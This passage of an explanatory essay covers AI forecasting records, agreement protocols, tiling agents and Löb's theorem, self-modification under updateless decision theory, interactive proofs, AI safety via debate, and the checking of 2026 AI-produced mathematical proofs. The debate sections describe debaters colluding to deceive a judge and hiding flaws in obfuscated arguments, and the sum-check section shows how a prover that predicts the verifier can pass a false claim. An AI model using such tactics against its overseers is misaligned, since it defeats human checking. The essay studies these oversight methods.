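| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team is better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

This record supports treating the best bots as roughly equal to skilled people on similar questions. It provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead, since the Cup's questions cover only about four months. Performance can also drop when the type of question changes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes tests from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chances of a stock market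 crash.

A good record can also come from copying. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top AI systems on its benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But on some of the benchmark's questions, forecasters can see a prediction market's current price. *The copier line*, an analysis of those questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Trading on their forecasts at that price would have given no clear advantage.

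Some evidence suggests that AI systems can beat the market. Hindustan Times reports that the start-up FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with market prices. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this was the sixth-best return in the history of Kalshi, the market he used. With so many people betting, a few will get very high returns by luck, so one extreme case is weak evidence of skill.

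### Reaching agreement with a model

A person who works with an AI system can combine its forecast with their own instead of choosing between them. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, treats his firm's AI like another professional whose views can improve his predictions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), by Natalie Collina and colleagues, gives conditions under which exchanging views in this way leads to agreement and greater accuracy.

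Suppose that each day a person and a model estimate the chance of rain, then take turns revising their estimates in light of each other's. Consider all the days on which the person estimates 50% in a given round and the model then estimates 70%. The model is "conversation-calibrated" if it rains on 70% of those days, and if its estimate also matches how often it rains for every other pair of estimates and every round. The person's estimates must meet the same condition.

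If both meet it over enough days, then on all but a fraction δ of the days they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. For example, they come within ten percentage points on 90% of days after at most 1,000 rounds. This is a worst-case limit, and real conversations may be much shorter.

The proof tracks squared error. On the days in the example, the person's 50% has an average squared error of 0.25 and the model's 70% has an average of 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between their estimates. So if they are still at least ε apart on more than a fraction δ of days, the next reply reduces the average error by at least ε²δ. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so they can stay this far apart for at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. On the days when they agree, their final estimates are more accurate on average than either's initial estimates.

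The person doesn't have to follow the model's reasoning, and the result assumes nothing about how the original model works. A standard calibration algorithm can adjust any model's replies until they meet the condition. Calibration alone requires no knowledge of the weather, as Foster and Vohra's method shows. But replies that are calibrated for each thing the person has just said are on average at least as accurate as what the person said.

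Calibration still depends on learning what happened each day, so the method can't help with questions that nobody ever settles. The person and the model can also agree without having used everything they know. Suppose each privately sees the toss of a different fair coin, and both have to estimate the chance that the two coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw.

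## Can a reasoner prove that its successor will reason and choose well?

A proof about a successor's program doesn't depend on a track record, so it can cover situations that have never come up, and nobody has to learn afterwards whether the successor's answers were right. It also fits the Vingean principle, because a reasoner might prove that all its successor's actions will meet some condition without working out what those actions are.

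Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves, with similar goals. They called these "tiling" agents because the design repeats like a tile. A design tiles if it gives an agent no motive to change it in later selves or successors. The most straightforward version, written in formal logic, runs into a limit closely related to Gödel's theorems.

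### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a simple agent to explain the difficulty. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, then takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action if it isn't.

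Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. Now suppose that the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, whose default is no worse. The same argument should apply:

1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
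3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its default, which is no worse than the present agent's.

The present agent will accept the successor only if the suggester can carry out this argument inside T. Step 1 follows from the successor's program. But step 2 requires T to prove that whatever T proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents this.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved the theorem in the 1950s. It applies to any theory T that includes basic arithmetic. Here T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ, and □φ is the sentence in T's language that expresses this. The theorem states that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. In other words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ.

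The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, then it proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because that is what ψ says. It also proves that it proves ψ, since it can check the proof. Combining the two, it proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 for itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
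3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". It therefore proves "if T proves ψ, then φ".
4. That sentence is ψ, so T has proved ψ.
5. T can confirm that it has proved ψ, and step 3 then gives it φ.

A theory that proved that everything it proves is true would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1. The agent needs T to give this guarantee only for proofs that the successor's actions are at least as good as the agent's default. But if T gives even that guarantee, Löb's theorem implies that T proves that every available action is at least as good as the default, including any that would destroy the world. Unless the default is the worst option, a sound theory can't prove this, so the agent must reject the successor, even if it is an exact copy of the agent.

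T also cannot prove that the theorems of a successor with stronger axioms are all true, because those theorems include everything that T proves. T can prove this about some weaker theories, though. ZFC, for example, proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, so an agent that uses ZFC could approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic.

This limit applies to the successor's axioms, not its skill. The approval argument does not depend on how the successor's suggester works, so that suggester could be far faster and more inventive than the present agent's. An agent can approve a successor that finds much better actions, as long as the successor justifies them from weaker axioms.

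### Why the obstacle is partly useful

Suppose an agent wants to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. Each minute it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its program and situation unchanged. If it trusts its own proofs, it can reason: "If I wait, then a minute from now I will either press the button or have proved that I will press it later. Either way I will press it, so I can wait." It reasons the same way every minute and never presses the button.

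Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't infer that a conclusion is true from the existence of a later proof of it, so it can't complete the argument and presses the button now. The same obstacle blocks both harmless rewrites and this mistake, so a good solution has to allow the rewrites while still preventing the mistake.

### Chains of theories

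The simplest workaround is to start the agent with more axioms than it needs. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right about certain claims, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The proofs cover only claims that a computer could refute by finding a counterexample, such as "the AI never destroys the world". This excludes "I will press the button eventually", because no finite wait refutes it. Comparisons of total reward are covered if the agent discounts later rewards steeply enough for the total to be finite.

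Even in this sequence, no successor has a logically stronger theory than its maker. Each theory proves the next one consistent, and by Gödel's theorem, two consistent theories can't prove each other consistent.

Someone outside the system who accepts a stronger theory can prove more. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) added a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" to HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They justified it with a large-cardinal assumption, the assumption that a certain enormous infinite set exists. They extended the method to systems that replace themselves by using an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions.

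A software project called *climber*, written for the proof assistant Lean, strengthens a theory by adding axioms. A proposer, planned to be a language model in the full version, suggests new axioms with a certificate of their soundness, and Lean's checker admits them only if the certificate is valid. The successor theory is stronger than its predecessor, but the certificates use a separate language that has to be stronger still, and by Löb's theorem that language can't certify itself. The theory can therefore grow only as far as users already trust the certificate language.

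### Acting on "provable" instead of "true"

Another approach leaves T as it is and changes what the agent requires before it acts. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a hypothetical machine that may perform some action once it has proved a claim A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons from the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can then conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It still has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

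Letting the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A solves the problem for the assistant, but not in every similar case. For example, the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It could not act on that combined statement, even though a proof of either half would permit the action.

Weaver's solution adds a new term, "assertible", to the theory. A claim is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The theory's axioms allow the inference from any claim A to "A is assertible", but they contain no general rule for the reverse inference.

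Such a rule would cause a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, because the theory lets us infer from any claim that the claim is assertible. But if L is assertible, then L is false, so L cannot be true. With the missing rule, we could then infer that L is not assertible, because a false sentence is never assertible. But if L is not assertible, then L is true, so L would be both true and false.

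Without the rule, Weaver's system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical claim is assertible. So the designer can safely let the machine act on "A is assertible", and the machine can then rely on its assistant's report without reading the proof.

This permission doesn't bring back endless procrastination. If the button-pressing agent waited forever, "I will press the button eventually" would be false, and the system could never have proved it assertible.

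Weaver's machine can rely on an assistant as strong as itself, which the original agent could not. But the system's endorsement covers only its own axioms, so it doesn't extend to an assistant with stronger ones. The machine also can't prove that its trust is justified, so the designer has to supply that trust by deciding that "assertible" is good enough to act on.

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) makes a similar change to the definition of a good successor. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. We want every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate.

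Suppose a program is good if it accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors. A program that accepts exactly the successors it can prove good will not accept itself, because of Löb's theorem. Payor changes the definition so that a good program accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in this same new sense. The program can now immediately prove itself good, because it accepts chocolate and accepts a successor only when it has a proof that the successor is good.

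The new program accepts every successor that the old one did, and it accepts the old program, which could not accept itself. But it rejects a program that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because accepting it would require relying on one more level of proof. It also can't in general accept a successor that relies on a theory strong enough to prove the new program's theory consistent, because a proof in the stronger theory may have no counterpart in the weaker one. Only someone who already believes that the new program's theory is sound can conclude that the whole chain will accept chocolate.

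Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone had proposed it 13 years earlier. He suspects that Löb's theorem causes trouble when a proof of fixed length has to show that proofs of any length can be trusted. But limiting proof length doesn't by itself remove the difficulty, since Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

### Beliefs that vouch for themselves

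The same derivation works for an agent that forms beliefs instead of proofs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists the conditions the derivation needs. The agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs. It believes the consequences of what it believes, and it believes every theorem of the logic that describes it. Whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

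Standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions once they allow self-reference, and absurd conclusions follow. One widely used logic of belief includes the axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes all theorems, including this axiom, so Löb's theorem implies that it does believe a contradiction. In the standard logic of knowledge, which assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, the agent ends up knowing every claim, including false ones.

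Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid this result. For instance, the derivation would fail at its first step for an agent that sometimes believes something without believing that it believes it. Such logics can describe an agent that reasons about itself without contradiction, but consistency gives the agent no particular reason to approve a successor stronger than itself.

### Trust as having no wish to modify

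In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that he has lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem. He thinks results about probability can be strong enough while relying on less suspicious solutions. He would also rather prove that the whole system is safe than require a separate proof for every action.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

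*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Whether an agent trusts another therefore depends on which modifications are possible. If every available change would make a bad successor worse, an agent trusts that successor in this sense while still expecting it to do badly.

Many agents don't trust even their own later selves. Suppose a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10. An agent that updates on what it sees will refuse, so before the toss it would want to modify its later self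 to pay.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations, so it pays the $10. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses an action for each observation separately, while his second, UDT 1.1, chooses a policy for all possible observations at once.

If the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, UDT 1.1 tiles because the agent can include in its policy any behaviour that a modification would force. But a single calculation then settles the whole policy, so no part of the agent has to trust another part. A powerful agent can't realistically settle everything in one calculation, because it has to do new thinking in new situations.

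An agent using UDT 1.0 calculates each choice when it comes up, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. It may therefore press red both times, though it would be better off modifying itself to press green.

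### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 3 of *Understanding Trust* gives conditions under which a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For example, suppose a robot will take either a mountain road or a valley road tomorrow. It can spend today charging its battery, rewiring itself so that it must take a particular road, or pretending to rewire itself, which would look the same from outside. If it charges, the mountain road is worth 10 and the valley road 6. If it doesn't charge, the mountain road is worth 2 and the valley road 7.

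The theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** A modification forces the agent's response to one other observation, and the forced response is not itself a modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** Modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then taking the forced action anyway. The world doesn't reward or punish modification as such.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving its later action to "whichever action belongs to the best plan" as it would by following the best plan it could name.
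- **Action Coordination:** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best plan. This rules out cases like the two buttons.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** The agent is certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, although it need not know which action the rule will choose.

The proof compares each row of the table with the row above and shows that its value is at least as high. The last column gives the robot's values when the modification forces it to take the valley road.

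| | What the agent evaluates | Reason | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Modifying itself today to force a later action | | 7 |
| = | Pretending to modify itself, and taking that later action anyway | Fine-Grained Fairness | 7 |
| ≤ | The best unmodified action today, given that later action | Pretending is one of the unmodified actions | 7 |
| ≤ | The best plan for both days | The forced action is one of the later actions | 10 |
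| ≤ | The best unmodified action today, given "whichever later action belongs to the best plan" | Faith in Joint Argmax | 10 |
| = | The best unmodified action today, given "whichever later action my rule chooses" | Action Coordination | 10 |
| = | The best unmodified action today | Knowledge of Decision Procedure | 10 |

The robot therefore charges its battery and leaves the choice of road to its later self. The agent in the proof doesn't have to predict its later action, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle in form.

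Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. It requires the agent to value an action described only as "the best one" at least as highly as if it had already identified that action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The assumption is harmless with only two roads, because the robot can compare all its plans. If it had as many plans as there are in chess, it might never find the best one. Suppose it values charging and then taking "whichever road belongs to the best plan" at only 6.5. It will then prefer to force its later self to take the valley road, for a value of 7, although its later self would have chosen better.

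The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues have a framework that permits this without contradiction, but no real computer could run it. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax the limits on modification, though perhaps not completely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

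The theorem also gives a reasoner no reason to defer to a more capable successor with better standards than its own. The updateless agent judges today's action and tomorrow's with the same initial probabilities. Its later self follows the same rule and, in the sense that matters for the decision, knows no more than the agent does now. The theorem therefore gives the agent a reason not to interfere only when its later self chooses by the agent's present standards.

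### What logical induction would need to add

Demski and colleagues turn to logical induction because it deals with both weaknesses of the proof. An inductor can have well-behaved beliefs about its own prices, and it needn't know the consequences of everything it believes. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction. Demski's work with Martín Soto also produced a version of updateless decision theory for such agents, but Demski and colleagues say it wasn't very good and didn't yield a tiling theorem.

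An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, but an inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything, so it would be foolish to honour every commitment those prices would have recommended. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has learned by thinking unless it has a good reason not to.

A variation on Omega's game shows what would count as a good reason. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses. If Omega predicts only what you would do after the tosses you saw, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over what you would do after every possible series of practice tosses, you should ignore the ones you saw and always pay. You should therefore use the evidence exactly when Omega's prediction takes it into account. Nobody has yet worked out how to make an inductor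 treat the results of its own thinking this way.

It is also unclear what counts as an observation for an agent that changes its mind by thinking. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's complete list of prices as the observation. But an inductor has prices for only finitely many claims on any day, and a claim describing all those prices would be far longer than any claim it has priced. The inductor therefore assigns no probability to its own possible states of belief. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has suggested extra rules for the probabilities of these long claims.

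An updateless agent must also have sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took a given action in a given state of belief. Demski and colleagues suggest two more rules that might help: the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and confidence in a general law should carry over to each of its instances, however long. They conjecture that some version of these rules would be enough for a tiling theorem but haven't proved it.

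### An unreviewed attempt to weaken the assumption

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and unreviewed draft from 2026, tries to replace Faith in Joint Argmax with something an agent could learn. It first lets the agent undervalue "whichever action belongs to the best plan" by some amount ε. This error enters the argument only once, and later steps don't magnify it, so the agent can prefer a modification by at most ε.

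The draft then uses a learning agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer described in 2023. The agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. It considers hypotheses, each with a recommended action and a promised reward, and tests them by comparing the rewards it receives with those promised. The draft argues that the agent's average error and the average strength of its preference for modifying itself both approach zero.

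An agent's average error can approach zero while it continues to make large errors. Suppose the error is 1 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero on all other days. After 10,000 days the agent has made 100 large errors, but its average error is 0.01. That might be acceptable for repeated small decisions, but a single irreversible modification made on a day with a large error could be disastrous.

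The draft's main result also assumes that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it would do in another. The draft offers two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can settle for the best policy among those that meet a weaker condition, which may exclude the best policy overall. Or it can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It can pretend to make modifications instead of making them, because pretending has the same value, but it would have to actually try every other harmful combination. An agent that makes only one decision can't use the second method.

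The draft keeps the fairness assumption and the strict limits on modification. It also assumes the extra rules about long claims and general laws that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would help. Even if its proofs are correct, they apply only when the agent and its successor share one set of prices. The draft leaves open what happens if the successor runs its own inductor, as a separately built successor would.

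## Can a weaker reasoner check a stronger one's answers instead of trusting it?

Proving that a particular answer is right may be much easier than proving that a successor will always reason well. Anyone who multiplies 83 by 97 can confirm that 8,051 isn't prime, no matter who suggested those factors. Checking answers this way fits the Vingean principle, because the checker doesn't have to predict what the stronger reasoner will say. It also works when the stronger reasoner has different goals, since a good check rejects a false answer whatever the motive behind it.

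Most hard questions don't have answers that are so easy to check. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, which make many more of them checkable. A prover with possibly unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with limited computing time tests it by asking questions chosen partly at random. The prover may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover must have only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

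### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990, is a simple example. Let g(x, y) = x + 2y + xy, and suppose the prover claims to know the total of g over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 4, so the true total is 7. Both parties work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

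1. The prover adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as an unknown, X. It sends the result, 3X + 2. The verifier adds the values of this line at X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 2 + 5 = 7, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. The line's value there is 17, so the prover is now committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 17.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y), which is 5 + 7Y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, and they do, since 5 + 12 = 17.
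4. The verifier picks a second random number, say 3, where the new line's value is 26. It then works out g(5, 3) = 5 + 6 + 15 = 26 for itself and accepts the claim.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 8. The values of the true line, 3X + 2, at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so the prover has to send a different line whose values there add up to 8, such as 4X + 2. Two different lines agree on at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick, and these two agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 22 where the true one gives 17, so the prover has to defend another false total.

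It might then send 5 + 12Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. When the verifier picks 3, this line gives 41. But g(5, 3) is 26, so the verifier rejects the claim.

A false answer goes undetected only if the verifier picks the one number where a false line agrees with the true one. The chance of this is at most 1 in 101 in each of the two rounds, so the prover succeeds in lying with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. If the verifier runs the whole protocol five times with fresh random numbers, that limit falls to about three in a billion.

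The prover must not be able to predict the verifier's random numbers. If the prover knew that the verifier would pick 5, it could send 59X + 25. The values of this line at 0 and 1 are 25 and 84, which add up to 109, or 8 modulo 101. Its value at 5 is 320, or 17 modulo 101, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would accept the false total.

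Adding up four numbers is easier than running the protocol, but with 100 variables the sum has 2^100 terms, while the protocol takes only 100 rounds. If each variable appears only to the first power and both parties work modulo a 20-digit prime, the chance of accepting a false total is less than one in a million billion.

### What interaction makes it possible to check

The protocol can also check claims about logical puzzles, because logical statements can be turned into polynomials. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "x and y" becomes xy. Adding up the values of a puzzle's polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones gives the number of solutions. A prover can therefore convince the verifier that a puzzle has no solution, even though nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of that.

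Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of questions that an interactive proof can settle with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the set that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a prover can convince the verifier that the first player can force a win in a game on a very large board, if the game must end after a fixed number of moves. A written winning strategy may be too long for anyone to read, because it needs a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent might make.

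The theorem holds regardless of the prover's goals, track record or computing power, but it requires an exact statement and a verifier that follows the protocol correctly. An honest prover may also need an impractical amount of computing time to answer the verifier's questions.

The sum-check protocol also needs a polynomial that represents the whole calculation. Nobody knows how to write that polynomial if some steps require human judgement, such as deciding whether a summary is fair. This limitation matters more for people who want help from AI systems.

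### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second strong AI system. The two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which one wins.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a program that runs for about a million steps. Alice states what was in the computer's memory halfway through. If her final result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and Bob says which. Alice then states what was in memory at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice is right about everything, Bob has no mistake to point to, so he loses.

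Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with only polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate of polynomial length. Interactive proofs cover the same range, but in a debate the judge doesn't need to ask random questions, and the disputed step can be a matter of human judgement. The proof assumes that both debaters play optimally and that each wants to defeat the other, so it doesn't apply if they cooperate to deceive the judge.

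Optimal play in a debate may take more computing time than any real system has, so a debater defending the right answer could still lose. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side can always win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This requires that the honest debater can carry out a polynomial-length procedure, with human judgements at certain steps, that would give the right answer. If the human judgements vary at random, small changes in their probabilities must not greatly change the result.

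### Arguments with a hidden flaw

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob runs a quick test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false, and Bob can't tell which one to challenge.

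The judge could run Bob's test in this example, but many arguments have no such test. Bob would then insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which is also what a dishonest critic of a sound argument would say. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Under the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025), Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of finding the false one. Alice must then choose a claim and argue that his probability for it is too high or too low. Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, which fits his view that one of them is false. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't show that he is wrong about any particular range.

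Alice could do so if she knew the factors, because she could pick a range that contains no factor and argue that 90% was too low. The result therefore assumes that the honest debater has computing resources comparable to the dishonest one's. A weaker reasoner would need an honest ally about as strong as the system it wants to check.

The protocol also needs an assumption called stability to ensure that a debater with a true claim can win. Roughly, the conclusion must not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of the steps. An argument with 1,000 independent, necessary steps is unstable. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance, and Alice may be unable to show that 99.9% is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that without stability an honest estimator can still defeat false claims. However, some true claims also fail,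 and their defenders have to look for more stable arguments.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many places in a debate the judge has to look at. For any question that an efficient debate can settle, this number need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of places. This reduces the work of human checking, but it still relies on debaters who play optimally.

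*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover. It extends efficient interactive proofs to some calculations that consult an outside source, which this field uses to represent human judgement. It also covers "arguments", which are protocols that are secure only against provers with limited computing power. Arguments need no second strong system, but they would not protect a verifier from the unlimited prover in Shamir's theorem.

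### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians now face this problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with claimed progress on 372 mathematical problems. Many of the manuscripts are over 100 pages long. Some came with formal proofs in Lean, the language that the *climber* project uses. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a small program can check each one.

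Mathematicians already had reason to want such proofs. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. According to the Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on the proof but couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

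Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported machine-checkable proofs for 127 of the 372 problems at release, about a third. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the figure at 42%. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

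The warning proved correct within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts. Other errors could spread between manuscripts in the same way. Leech and colleagues note that a 62-page proof about equations with fractional solutions relies on two other results from the release that nobody had yet confirmed.

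Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which were still more than half of the total in late November.

Formal proofs allow much faster checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take a person more than six months.

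A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran several independent checkers on a copy of the proof that could not execute malicious code. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

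Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. The checkers also share Lean's axioms, and by Gödel's theorem any proof that those axioms are consistent needs assumptions beyond them. But people had accepted these axioms long before this proof appeared, so accepting them doesn't require trusting Claude.

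### Does the checked statement match the question?

The checkers confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. People still have to check that this statement is the one they meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The formula "a − b + b = a" is therefore false for natural numbers when a = 2 and b = 3, although it is true for all integers.

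On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this is usually much less work than checking the proofs. One of the most important results in the release, a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, has a 199-page written proof, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reports that two independent tools compared the statement for Alpöge's proof with Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis and found that the two matched.

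The written explanation can also differ from the formal proof. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument.

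AI systems have made it much faster to translate ordinary proofs into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math said it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising another very long proof. These translations need checking too, as experts found many errors in a paper from Meta in May that claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks.

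### What a check leaves out

Even a perfect check may explain very little. After the sum-check protocol, the verifier knows the total is 7 but may not know why. Alpöge said he was presenting his argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and mathematicians expect to spend months learning from the proof.

A checker also can't assess claims outside the formal statement, such as whether a valid proof's ideas are new. Scientific American reported in August that two of OpenAI's most exciting earlier results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although the company had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

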